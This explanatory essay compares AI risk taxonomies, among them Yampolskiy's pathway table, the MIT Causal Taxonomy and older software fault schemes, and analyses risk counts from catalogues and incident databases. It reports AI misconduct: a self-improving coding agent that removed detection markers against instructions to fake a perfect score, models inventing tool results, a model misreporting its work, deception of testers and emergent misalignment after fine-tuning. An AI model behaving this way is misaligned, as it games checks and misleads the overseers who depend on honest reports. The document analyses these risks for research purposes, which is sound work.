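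1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies records of its own test results and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from existing software, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and new working methods, such as trying a problem several times and choosing the best solution. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, which is what recursive self-improvement requires.

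The experiment measures how well AI can do one narrow kind of AI research. Thirty points is a substantial gain. On the same benchmark, Google's models rose from 34.2% to 67.2% between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the two sets of tests are not directly comparable. The agents changed only the tools and procedures around the language model, and people had fixed the tests and the method of choosing agents from the archive in advance. A single run took about two weeks. The models in the experiment are now old, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models could achieve in the same way.

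Other systems have fewer limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. If a company sold such an agent and it made itself dangerous on a customer's computer, the case would fit pathway h in the ordinary sense of "post-deployment". *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can even edit the procedure they use to make changes.

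In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its agents. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a software tool when it hadn't, and invented the result. To detect this, the researchers inserted markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. One agent reached the perfect score of 2 after two modifications, but it had removed the markers from its code, against its instructions. The detector therefore found nothing, and the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

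The agent changed itself in a way that its makers had forbidden, and raised its score by disabling the measurement, much as in wireheading. By Yampolskiy's definition, this is a small and harmless example of g. By the regress objection it is c, because people designed a score that an agent could raise by cheating. The reply to that objection, which traces causes back only to the point where people lost control, also gives c, because people never lost control. The agents ran in a sandbox, the archive recorded every change, and the researchers noticed the trick. The reply therefore keeps the last column only by changing its definition, so that it depends mainly on whether people could still stop the system rather than on whether the system changed itself.

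### Broad harm from narrow training

Emergent misalignment can also look like a danger from the system itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for broad but uneven misalignment that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. In an experiment described in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

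The kind of harm depends on the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

Even when nobody asks for the broader harm, its cause is external by Yampolskiy's definition, because people choose the data and run the training. The label "independently" doesn't fit, since the model doesn't rewrite itself. The case belongs under c if a developer didn't foresee the effect before release, and under a if somebody wanted it. If a customer fine-tunes a model that is already in use, the case belongs under d if the effect was unforeseen and under b if somebody wanted it. If the result surprises everyone, that shows only that people don't understand their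 training method well enough.

They can also partly reverse the effect. In the Llama experiment, the researchers took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned one. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% with one version of the method and 20.8% with another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If developers can turn this into a reliable warning, ignoring that warning would be a fairly ordinary design mistake.

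### The least likely path

Yampolskiy can call a self-aware machine's rebellion the least likely path to danger and still consider growth from a seed a likely route to superintelligence, because these are probabilities of different things. The second estimate assumes that somebody creates a superintelligence and concerns how they do it. The first is about a chain of events in which growth from a seed is only one link. Let S be the creation of a superintelligence, G its growth from a seed, A its becoming self-aware, and R a rebellion that results. The probability of the whole chain is

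P(S) × P(G given S) × P(A given S and G) × P(R given S, G and A).

Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. Growth from a seed is the most likely step, but the rebellion is still very unlikely.

Pathway g could be a serious danger even if a self-improving system never becomes self-aware or rebels, as in the films. Yampolskiy warns that a system that keeps improving may need ever more resources, and that acquiring them could harm all life on Earth. The coding agent that removed its markers needed no self-awareness or wish to rebel, only a score that rewarded the change.

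The claim that rebellion is the least likely pathway is harder to defend. Read literally, it means that rebellion is less likely than an unfriendly AI arriving in an alien signal or a cosmic ray flipping the one bit for friendliness, both of which Yampolskiy considers remote. He and Spellchecker also ranked dangers from the surroundings well above rebellion. Hardware errors are common, but the known ones cause crashes, nonsense and wrong answers. It is much easier to accept ranking deliberate harm and design mistakes above rebellion, since both have already produced many dangerous systems.

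## Separating who caused a danger, whether it was intended and when

Each of the four columns in the 2016 table uses one label to cover who or what acted, whether anyone intended harm, and whether the cause came from inside the system. "By mistake", for example, means that people acted without intending harm and that the cause came from outside the AI. "Independently" means that the cause came from inside, but it leaves open whether the AI intended the harm. One label is enough only if the three answers always occur in the same few combinations.

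Researchers who classified faults in ordinary software and hardware had faced similar questions long before 2016, and they kept the answers apart.

### Flaws in ordinary software

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documents 50 actual security flaws. It classifies each flaw by how it entered the system, when it entered and where in the system it was, so each one appears in three lists rather than in a single category.

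To classify how a flaw arose, they first separate intentional flaws from inadvertent ones, then divide the intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious. In one of their examples, a cash machine should pay out only if the number a customer types matches the number on the card, but a programmer adds code so that 9999 also works with any card. If the programmer wants to steal money, the flaw is malicious. If the programmer added the number to test the machine and forgot to remove it, the flaw is intentional but non-malicious. The code, the date and the location are the same in both cases, so only the answer to how the flaw arose changes.

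Landwehr and colleagues admit that "characterizing intention is tricky", and one of their own categories shows why. A covert channel lets programs pass information in a way the designers never intended, yet they list it as intentional because it often arises in a service that the designers included on purpose. Similarly, OpenAI deliberately added a thumbs-up signal for GPT-4o but didn't want a sycophantic model. Anyone using "intentional" in a classification has to choose whether it describes the feature or its harmful effect.

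"A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws" (1994) defines timing more clearly than Yampolskiy's taxonomy does. It classifies flaws by whether they entered the software during development, maintenance or operation. Maintenance covers controlled changes after the first release, and operation covers changes to software in use, including unauthorized ones. Of the paper's 50 flaws, 38 entered during development, 3 during maintenance and 9 during operation, though the sample wasn't random. Under these categories, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would count as maintenance, and the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt would count as operation.

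However, they also count viruses and Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones) as flaws. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats the researcher Howard's objection that when a system has a virus, the flaw is the underlying defect, not the virus. Pathway b has the same problem because it covers both attacks and harmful orders.

### Faults in dependable systems

Carl Landwehr also co-wrote a broader scheme that deals with Howard's objection. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), defines a fault as the cause of an error, and an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system's service departs from what it should be. A vulnerability is an internal fault that allows an external fault to do harm. The virus and the defect it exploits are therefore both faults, and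 an investigator can classify each separately.

They classify faults by eight either-or questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| When did it arise? | during development, or during use |
| Where is it? | inside the system, or outside |
| What produced it? | nature, or people |
| What does it affect? | hardware, or software |
| Did somebody want to do harm? | malicious, or non-malicious |
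| Was the action deliberate? | deliberate, or non-deliberate |
| Was the person competent? | accident, or incompetence |
| Does it last? | permanent, or transient |

Eight questions with two answers each give 2^8 = 256 combinations, but Avižienis and colleagues identified only 31 as likely. Many of the others make no sense. A cosmic ray has no objective, for instance, so the questions about malice, deliberateness and competence don't apply to it.

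This scheme separates several cases that share a column in the 2016 table. A cosmic ray is a natural fault from outside the system, a worn circuit is a natural fault inside it, and a production defect is a natural fault from the development stage. The scheme also covers harmful decisions by well-meaning people as deliberate but non-malicious faults, which often result from trade-offs to save money or make a system easier to use. The reckless manager who releases dosing software despite a tester's warning fits this category better than "on purpose" or "by mistake". The manager who is certain that children will get overdoses fits less well, because Avižienis and colleagues assume that people who make such decisions don't realize they are causing a fault.

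They added the question about competence because some very harmful mistakes come from people who aren't qualified for the work. A whole organization can be incompetent too. Their example is the $1.5 billion wasted on a failed replacement for the American air traffic control system. They expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether a fault was an accident or incompetence, so the question makes the classification more precise only when somebody can answer it.

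| Question | Landwehr and colleagues | Avižienis and colleagues | Yampolskiy's 2016 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people mean harm? | separate question | separate question | part of the cause |
| Did people or nature cause it? | not a separate question | separate question | part of the cause |
| Was the source inside the system? | not asked (they record which component has the flaw) | separate question | part of the cause |
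| When did it arise? | development, maintenance or operation | development or use | before or after deployment |

Unlike both older schemes, Yampolskiy's table includes a cause that originates in the machine's own decisions. Landwehr and colleagues used "malicious code" only as shorthand for code that a malicious person had introduced, "not wishing to endow programs with intentions". That was sensible in 1994, but it doesn't help classify an AI that deceives its testers to protect a goal.

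### The MIT team's first split

Slattery and colleagues needed a classification they could apply to the hundreds of risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. They used best-fit framework synthesis, which meant choosing an existing scheme, trying to sort their material with it, changing whatever didn't work and trying again. This is quicker than building a scheme from scratch, but they acknowledge that the starting scheme influences how they view everything else.

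They ran this process twice because some of the published classifications they had collected described how risks arise and others described the resulting harms. A category like "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" can't be matched with one like "noisy training data". They started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues for harms, and from Yampolskiy's table for causes. They considered the table simple, comprehensive and sufficiently well defined, and Yampolskiy's paper was the fifth most cited work in their collection, with 116 citations.

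Before anybody could sort risks with the table, the team had to turn its columns into questions. They kept timing and divided Yampolskiy's cause into two variables, which they called cause and intent. Cause could be internal, external, both or unclear. Intent could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear. The eight cells translated as follows:

| Cells (before and after deployment) | 2016 heading | Cause | Intent |
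|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | On purpose | External | Intentional |
| c and d | By mistake | External | Unintentional |
| e and f | Environment | External | Environmental |
| g and h | Independently | Internal | Unintentional |

Timing had four values (before, after, both and unclear), so the new scheme allowed 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations, of which the old cells used eight. None of the old cells combined an internal cause with an intentional result. The team had mapped cells g and h as unintentional, although h includes the treacherous turn, which takes careful planning.

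"Environmental", as a value for intent, was in effect a label for harm without an intentional actor. The word was an odd choice, since an environment doesn't intend anything. The team's example was the risk that an AI might have unexpected bad effects "because of complexity", which has little to do with cosmic rays or alien signals.

### Three rounds of changes

In the first round, three authors sorted a sample of risks and found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intent, timing and other factors, which the scheme was supposed to record separately. They had mostly been noting who or what the source presented as acting, so they replaced "cause" with "actor", which could be an AI, a human, something else or ambiguous. They wanted "something else" as a separate value because one paper mentioned aliens, which are neither human nor ambiguous. They also moved "environmental" from intent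 to actor, because they had used it only when there was no actor and every such risk could count as unintentional. They renamed "unclear" as "ambiguous" because coders could confuse "unclear" with "unintentional".

In the second round, two authors sorted more risks and reduced each variable to two main values and "Other". This made the work easier, but it grouped aliens with the ambiguous cases again, just after the team had separated them.

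In the third round, four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" blurred the difference between an AI agent and an AI tool, because a gun can be used to kill people without being an actor, so the team changed "actor" to "entity". Two coders found the definitions of intent too vague. The early version had defined an intentional risk as one due to intentional action, and the team wrote less circular definitions. An expert also suggested recording severity and probability, which the team left for later work.

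### The final definitions

The finished scheme, the Causal Taxonomy of AI Risks, has three variables with three values each, or 27 combinations:

| Variable | Main values | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A human or an AI causes the risk by a decision or action | Another cause, or an ambiguous one |
| Intent | The risk is an expected (intentional) or unexpected (unintentional) outcome of pursuing a goal | Intent is unclear, or the risk could be either |
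| Timing | The risk occurs before or after deployment | Timing is unclear, or the risk occurs at both stages |

The coders followed the wording of each source and tried not to interpret it. If an author wrote that an AI might seize power, the coders recorded the AI as the entity without deciding whether this was plausible or which engineer might be to blame.

The definition of intent matters most for Yampolskiy's last column. In the 2016 table, "on purpose" always meant on purpose by people. In the MIT scheme, the goal can belong to a human or an AI. If an AI seeks computing power to achieve its goal and expects to take that power from people, the harm is an expected outcome, so the risk is intentional even though no human wanted it. The treacherous turn is therefore classified as AI, intentional and post-deployment. This combination did not exist in the 2016 table, but it is common in the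 MIT database. In a later version of the database, 51% of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals are classified as AI and intentional, and only 6% as AI and unintentional.

Coders can apply this definition without believing that machines have minds, because they only need a source that describes an AI as pursuing a goal with a foreseeable result. The number of "intentional" AI risks in the database is therefore evidence about how people write about AI, not about whether any AI has intentions.

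Expecting a result is also different from wanting it. By this definition, the manager who sells dosing software knowing that children will get overdoses causes an intentional risk, which matches Bentham's idea of oblique intention. The definition is less helpful with a reckless manager who thinks there is a 10% chance of overdoses, because the overdoses are then neither clearly expected nor clearly unexpected.

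Expected side effects are hard to classify in other areas too. An employer who replaces clerks with software expects them to lose their jobs, and a company that runs a data center expects it to use a lot of electricity, so both effects should count as intentional. In the first version of the database, coders recorded 52% of the risks about inequality and worse employment as intentional and 8% as unintentional, but for environmental harm the figures were 7% and 87%. The coders were following their sources, which may have described the two subjects differently. Still, a risk coded as intentional may involve no malice, and one coded as unintentional may have been foreseen.

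### Three cases under both schemes

The first case in the table is the MIT team's example for pathway b. The other two are dangers from Yampolskiy's paper, classified using the team's definitions.

| Case | 2016 cell | MIT coding |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses a chatbot to write fake political news | b | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| A programmer sabotages an AI during development | a | Human, intentional, pre-deployment |
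| A model deceives its testers so that it can pursue a hidden goal later | a, c, g or h, depending on the origin of the goal and the reading of "when" | AI, intentional, with timing that depends on the source |

The fake news fits the MIT scheme better because that scheme classifies risks by what caused them, not by how the AI became dangerous, and a person's decision to deceive voters can be that cause. If a chatbot invents a false story in reply to an honest question, the entity is coded as AI and the intent as unintentional. The coding therefore separates two cases that would need different remedies, even though the false text could be the same.

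The three variables capture little about the circumstances of sabotage. An outside hacker who alters the code during development is classified the same way as a staff programmer who does so, though a background check could stop only the programmer. Landwehr and colleagues don't separate the two either, since they treat both an authorized team member and an intruder as able to introduce the same kind of flaw. The timing assigned to sabotage still depends on whether the source describing it emphasizes the tampering or the harm that follows.

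In the third case, Yampolskiy's table at least separates cases by where the hidden goal came from. If a source concentrates on the deception, the MIT coding is the same wherever the goal came from: the entity is the AI, and the intent is intentional because the deception serves the AI's goal. If another source describes the same model as the result of careless training, the entity is human and the intent is unintentional. Both descriptions could be true of one model, since a developer's mistake can produce an AI that deceives people on purpose. A coder has to choose one of them or use "Other".

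GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI held back in September 2026, could be coded either way. One author might write that the model misreported its work to finish a task, and another that OpenAI had trained it to be too persistent. They would agree about the facts, but their accounts would appear in different parts of the database.

### What the new variables leave out

People could apply the MIT team's scheme to a large and varied collection of risks. In the first version, the team classified 86% of 777 risks by cause. They can also count human and AI causes separately from intent, which nobody could do with the four columns of the 2016 taxonomy.

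The final scheme no longer distinguishes between internal and external causes. The entity is an AI both when a seed AI rewrites its own goals and when a chatbot produces an insult it learned from the internet. Self-modification, Yampolskiy's test for an internal cause, has no equivalent in the scheme, so the entity variable can't be used to find out how common warnings about self-improvement are.

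The team also lost a useful answer to the regress objection, that every self-modification can be traced back to the people who built the system. At the first split, cause could be "both", as with an AI that is programmed by people to seek independence and then starts to improve itself. In the final scheme, a risk attributed equally to people and an AI belongs under "Other", together with hardware faults, aliens and vague warnings that name no cause. A large number under "Other" could therefore reflect mixed causes, causes that are neither human nor AI, or unclear writing.

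Slattery and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that assigning risks to a human or an AI simplifies reality, because many risks emerge from interactions between the two. Suppose a doctor accepts a wrong dose from an AI because its previous thousand suggestions were right. Neither the AI's error nor the doctor's failure to catch it would have harmed the patient alone. "Other" is the correct code, but it doesn't show that the hospital needs to fix both the software and the way doctors use it.

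The coding also needs more testing. Three authors shared the work, but only one coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. The team says that coding everything twice would reduce the risk of bias and error. In a trial of the paper selection, two people agreed on 21 of 23 articles, but this tested which papers to include, not how to classify the risks in them. The team has not formally tested whether outsiders using the definitions would reach the same codes.

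Such a test would have to allow for agreement by luck. In a later version of the database, 62% of risks are post-deployment, 13% are pre-deployment and 25% are "Other". Two people who assigned these labels at random in the same proportions would agree on

0.62² + 0.13² + 0.25² ≈ 0.46,

or 46% of the risks. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agreed on the timing of 80% of the risks, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or about 0.63, which is respectable but less impressive than 80% sounds.

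Coders can also disagree on any of the three variables. If they agreed 80% of the time on each, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three for only about 51% (0.8³) of the risks. The number of risks coded as human-caused may therefore be more reliable than the number coded as human-caused, intentional and pre-deployment.

### A decision tree and a longer list

Andrew Critch and David Krueger took a different approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES. They consider only AI that would transform the world unstoppably and in a way that humanity could not survive. Their decision tree sorts the ways people might come to deploy such a system by asking questions in a fixed order:

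1. Did the developers coordinate with one another? If not, the type is uncoordinated development.
2. If they did, did they recognize that the system would be unstoppable? If not, the type is unrecognized power.
3. If they did, did they recognize that it was misaligned? If not, the type is unrecognized misalignment.
4. If they did, did they choose to deploy it? The last two types are involuntary and voluntary deployment.

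The tree assigns each case a type at the first question that settles it, so no case can have two types. This solves the arithmetical problem of the 2016 table, because the probabilities of the types can be added without correcting for overlap. The tree also sorts cases by what the developers knew rather than by where a bad goal came from. If coordinated developers recognize a model's power but are fooled by its deception, the type is unrecognized misalignment, whether the goal came from sabotage, bad training or self-improvement.

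But when a case stops early, the tree doesn't record the distinctions that later questions would make. If the developers didn't coordinate, for example, the tree classifies the case the same way whether they deployed the system by accident or on purpose. It also leaves out harms that don't threaten human survival, such as fake news or a wrong dose of medicine.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adds questions instead of putting them in order. It describes six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, by seven attributes: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. Intent and entity are also in the MIT scheme, and competency resembles the question that Avižienis and colleagues added about human faults. The other four concern how many actors are involved and how the harm develops and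 spreads. Chin also maps the steps from each hazard to the resulting harm, which a list of attributes can't show.

Seven attributes would allow 128 combinations even if each had only two values. One author can manage that when studying six risks closely, but the MIT team had to classify hundreds of risks using sources that often lacked information about who acted or when.

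## What later catalogues counted

By 2026, 35% of the risks in the MIT database were intentional and 35% were unintentional. The equal shares don't necessarily mean that Yampolskiy persuaded the field to take deliberate harm as seriously as accidents. Later authors may have had other reasons for writing about deliberate harm, and most of what they describe isn't the kind he ranked first.

### Deliberate harm before the table

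The passage on intelligent viruses under pathway a is quoted from a paper Yampolskiy published in 2012. Other people had also described AI that somebody makes dangerous on purpose. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 2014 that it was easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they could recognize. In July 2015, an open letter from AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

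The best-known general accounts gave less space to such cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk divides failures into technical ones, where the AI doesn't work as its makers intended, and philosophical ones, where it does but they intended the wrong thing. Well-meaning people can cause both. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes "malignant failure modes", where "malignant" refers to how bad the outcome is rather than anyone's motives. Bostrom does consider developers who might pursue their own interests instead of their sponsor's, and treats this as a familiar problem between employers and staff. A 2014 survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy lists proposed responses to dangerous AI rather than the ways it might arise.

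The 2016 table was unusual in giving deliberate acts a column as large as the one for mistakes, but it didn't immediately change the field's habits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in June 2016, became one of the field's standard references and covered only accidents. By accidents they meant unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. All five of their problems would fit under pathways c or d. The narrow scope let them suggest experiments for each problem, which is hard to do for a list that runs from sabotage to alien signals.

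### Catalogues that used the table

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes the 2016 table as a similar matrix "with lower resolution". Their matrix has eight levels of AI power, from current programs to an AI that has spread through the galaxy, and ten columns for who or what is responsible. They consider only catastrophes that would kill everyone or end civilization.

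The extra rows separate kinds of deliberate harm that share a cell in the 2016 table. A swarm of small killer drones appears among the dangers of early robots, and a doomsday weapon for blackmailing the world appears several levels later. People would have different amounts of time to prepare for each.

Turchin and Denkenberger also add two causes to the usual pair, which Torres had called "errors" and "terrors". The first is people who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as the owners of an AI company who put profit before safety. Turchin and Denkenberger put the word in quotation marks because such people ignore what happens when many others reason the same way. If 50 companies each accept an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^50, or nearly 40%. The second is the interaction of several agents, as in an arms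 race, which a government can't stop by regulating only one of them. The reckless manager and the two firms that skip their safety tests were hard to place in the 2016 table, but this classification has a column for each case.

Benoît Otjacques wrote *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* in 2017 for a business ethics course. It keeps all eight cells and applies them to machine learning in companies. For pathway b, Otjacques found an experiment in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and an image classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign under every test condition. He knew of no real case of pathway e, AI from an unknown source.

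Yampolskiy himself later worked with half of the table. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, wanted to record harm that had already happened, so they kept only the "on purpose" and "by mistake" columns. They grouped their examples as follows:

| Cell | What Aliman and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| a | Five kinds of malicious use: fraud and other crime, sexual harassment and extortion, disinformation, voyeurism, and espionage. Also demonstrations by researchers |
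| b | Mostly demonstrations by security researchers |
| c | Five kinds of failure, including biased training data and products based on bad science |
| d | One kind of failure, due to uses or conditions that nobody had anticipated |

In one case under category a, a fraudster cloned the voice of a company's chief executive and obtained about $243,000. Aliman and colleagues admit that some cases are hard to place, and that people with different ethical views may disagree about whether a case belongs under a or c.

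*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes their causes as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively, and cites the 2016 paper for this division. It drops the 2016 taxonomy's two rows and changes what three of the columns contain. The environmental causes are competing companies and armies instead of cosmic rays. Accidents come from badly run organizations as well as faulty designs. Internal causes include an AI that pursues a flawed objective to extremes, which would have counted as a design mistake in the 2016 taxonomy.

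The column for deliberate harm changed least, and one of its examples closely resembles Yampolskiy's scenario of a hacker who reverses the goal of a cancer-curing system. In 2022, researchers altered an AI that designed non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX.

### Dangers with no culprit

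In a 2019 essay, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a third kind, which they called structural. Both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a chain of events. But AI can also change the situation in which people make decisions. If it made nuclear submarines easier to find, for example, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so act more hastily in a crisis, even if every system worked properly and nobody misused one.

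Hendrycks and colleagues included structural causes in the "environment" column. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) has four similar groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

This resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. Google DeepMind's "mistakes" are harms that an AI causes without realizing it, while Yampolskiy's are errors by designers and users. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already named accidents, misuse and structure, and Landwehr and colleagues had separated malicious from non-malicious flaws in 1994. Anyone who asks whether a person, a machine or the situation is to blame will probably arrive at similar groups.

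Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, move further from the 2016 arrangement by dividing causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They treat accidents as an "amplifier" that makes every other risk more likely or more severe, rather than as a separate category. Another amplifier is corporate indifference, when companies accept known risks for profit, much like Turchin and Denkenberger's "rational" risk-takers. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes. They also mention the MIT variables as an alternative scheme.

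### The MIT counts

Slattery and colleagues, who built the MIT scheme from the 2016 table, published counts in 2024 for 777 risks from 43 documents, and later for 1,725 risks from 74 documents:

| Variable | Value | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 30% |
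| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | 25% |

The second collection includes the first, so comparing their totals understates the change. If the team did not recode the earlier risks, about 41% of the added risks were attributed to humans and 35% to AI, whereas AI had the larger share in 2024. The share coded as intentional was still about 35%.

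Because the MIT definition allows an AI to act intentionally, the equal shares don't mean that authors wrote as often about malicious people as about accidents. Slattery and colleagues also counted the combinations, as percentages of all risks in the 2026 collection:

| Entity and intent | Before deployment | After deployment | Other timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 2% | 18% | 3% |
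| Human, unintentional | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| AI, intentional | under 2% | 5% | 3% |
| AI, unintentional | 2% | 14% | 4% |

Deliberate acts by people account for about 23% of the risks, or roughly two-thirds of the intentional ones. In the sources, risks caused by people are usually intentional, while those caused by an AI are more often unintentional.

### The route Yampolskiy ranked first

In the MIT database, the combination closest to AI that is malevolent by design is an intentional human act before deployment. It accounts for only 2% of the risks, a few dozen entries at most. Intentional human acts after deployment are nine times as common and form the largest combination in the database. Slattery and colleagues remark that human-caused risks before deployment receive "minimal attention".

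The gap comes partly from the coding rules, which could account for much of it. A drone that somebody builds to kill people could easily count as post-deployment, even though its makers meant it to be deadly from the start. Aliman and colleagues put deepfake crimes under category a, but MIT coders would normally record a fraudster's use of a finished voice-cloning program as post-deployment. In the 2020 paper, most of the actual malice is under category a, and category b contains mainly research. In the MIT counts, the post-deployment stage dominates.

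The true share for AI that is malevolent by design is therefore probably above 2%, but it must be well below 23%, since that figure includes all misuse of ordinary chatbots and image generators. The three MIT variables don't record whether somebody made or altered a system in order to do harm, but a reader could find the share by checking each human, intentional entry for this.

### What an entry measures

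Each entry records that an author included a risk in a classification, so even a perfect count of pathway a wouldn't measure how dangerous it is. Three of the documents in the collection have Laura Weidinger as their first author, so a risk that appears in all three is counted three times. One author may list phishing, voice cloning and fake invoices separately where another lists only "fraud". The collection also includes Yampolskiy's paper, so its warnings about sabotage and killer robots contribute to the counts.

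Entries also count equally, whatever they describe. The MIT subdomain for fraud includes students who use AI to plagiarize. A warning about plagiarism adds one to the total for deliberate harm, the same as a warning about an engineered pandemic.

The choice of documents also matters. The MIT team wanted broad classifications, so it excluded documents about only one category of risk, such as misuse or accidents, even though these could reflect years of work by specialists. It also excluded documents that were not in English.

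Turchin and Denkenberger deliberately omitted several ways of causing a catastrophe with narrow AI because publishing them "may suggest dangerous ideas to terrorists". This kind of caution affects the coverage of deliberate harm much more than that of accidents, since people don't set out to make programming errors. If other authors are equally careful, the catalogues will be least complete on the methods most useful to a malicious reader.

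A low count can still be useful. Slattery and colleagues warn that focusing too much on deployed systems may cause people to miss threats from development. If few authors have written about sabotage inside an AI company, a security team has fewer examples to learn from, however common sabotage is.

### Incidents coded by the same scheme

Records of actual harm come closer to measuring danger. The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems that have caused harm or nearly done so, mostly from the news. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to sort these incidents by the MIT taxonomies, as a proof of concept. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the results for 988 incidents:

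- 416 were intentional (42%) and 560 unintentional (57%).
- 281 had a human cause (28%) and 699 an AI cause (71%).
- 22 were pre-deployment (2%) and 958 post-deployment (97%).

Oddly, at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must be attributed to an AI, because only 281 incidents are attributed to humans and 8 to some other cause. Some of these may involve systems that did what they were built to do, such as surveillance software. In others, the language model may have listed the program that made a fake video as the cause instead of the person who ordered it, so the human share is probably too low.

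Newer figures come from another language-model system, built by Arcola AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview*, about half of all incidents were intentional and again only 2% were pre-deployment. The largest domain was "Malicious actors", mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. The system agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, though it still makes some errors. By March 2026, the database held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

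The incidents support Yampolskiy's claim that deliberate harm deserves attention. However, he emphasized people who set out to build machines hostile to humanity, while the incidents mostly involve other harms, such as scammers cloning voices to get money. The tiny share of pre-deployment incidents is unsurprising, because journalists can report a faulty product once customers have it but rarely learn what happened inside a laboratory unless the company tells them.

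Incident records also can't include a catastrophe that ended civilization, because it would end the records too. Even for lesser catastrophes, a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a certain kind had a constant 26% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. Ten years without one therefore make a higher annual chance hard to believe, but they don't show that the chance is small.

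Better records may help with ordinary harm. The MIT tracker scores incidents for severity in 13 categories, so users can leave out trivial ones, which they can't do in the risk database. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches a collection of news that includes 674 million articles from a single source, and labels incidents by entity, intent and timing. It groups reports of the same event and separates incidents from commentary and policy debate. A famous case therefore counts only once, but cases that no newspaper covers are still missing.

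### Adding up the pathways

Overlap between the pathways can make a large difference to the total risk. If each pathway has a 5% chance of making a certain system dangerous and the eight are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34,

or 34%. Simple addition gives 40%, which is correct only if no two pathways ever affect the same system. At the other extreme, if all eight always occur together, the total is just 5%. In general, the chance of at least one lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all. Without information about overlap, anything from 5% to 40% is possible.

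The pathways almost certainly aren't independent, partly because a malicious designer can include other kinds of fault and partly because different pathways may share a cause. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a chain in which competition leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks its AI system, and a person with malicious intent obtains it. The same cost-cutting could also leave bugs in the system, which would make both deliberate harm and accidents more likely.

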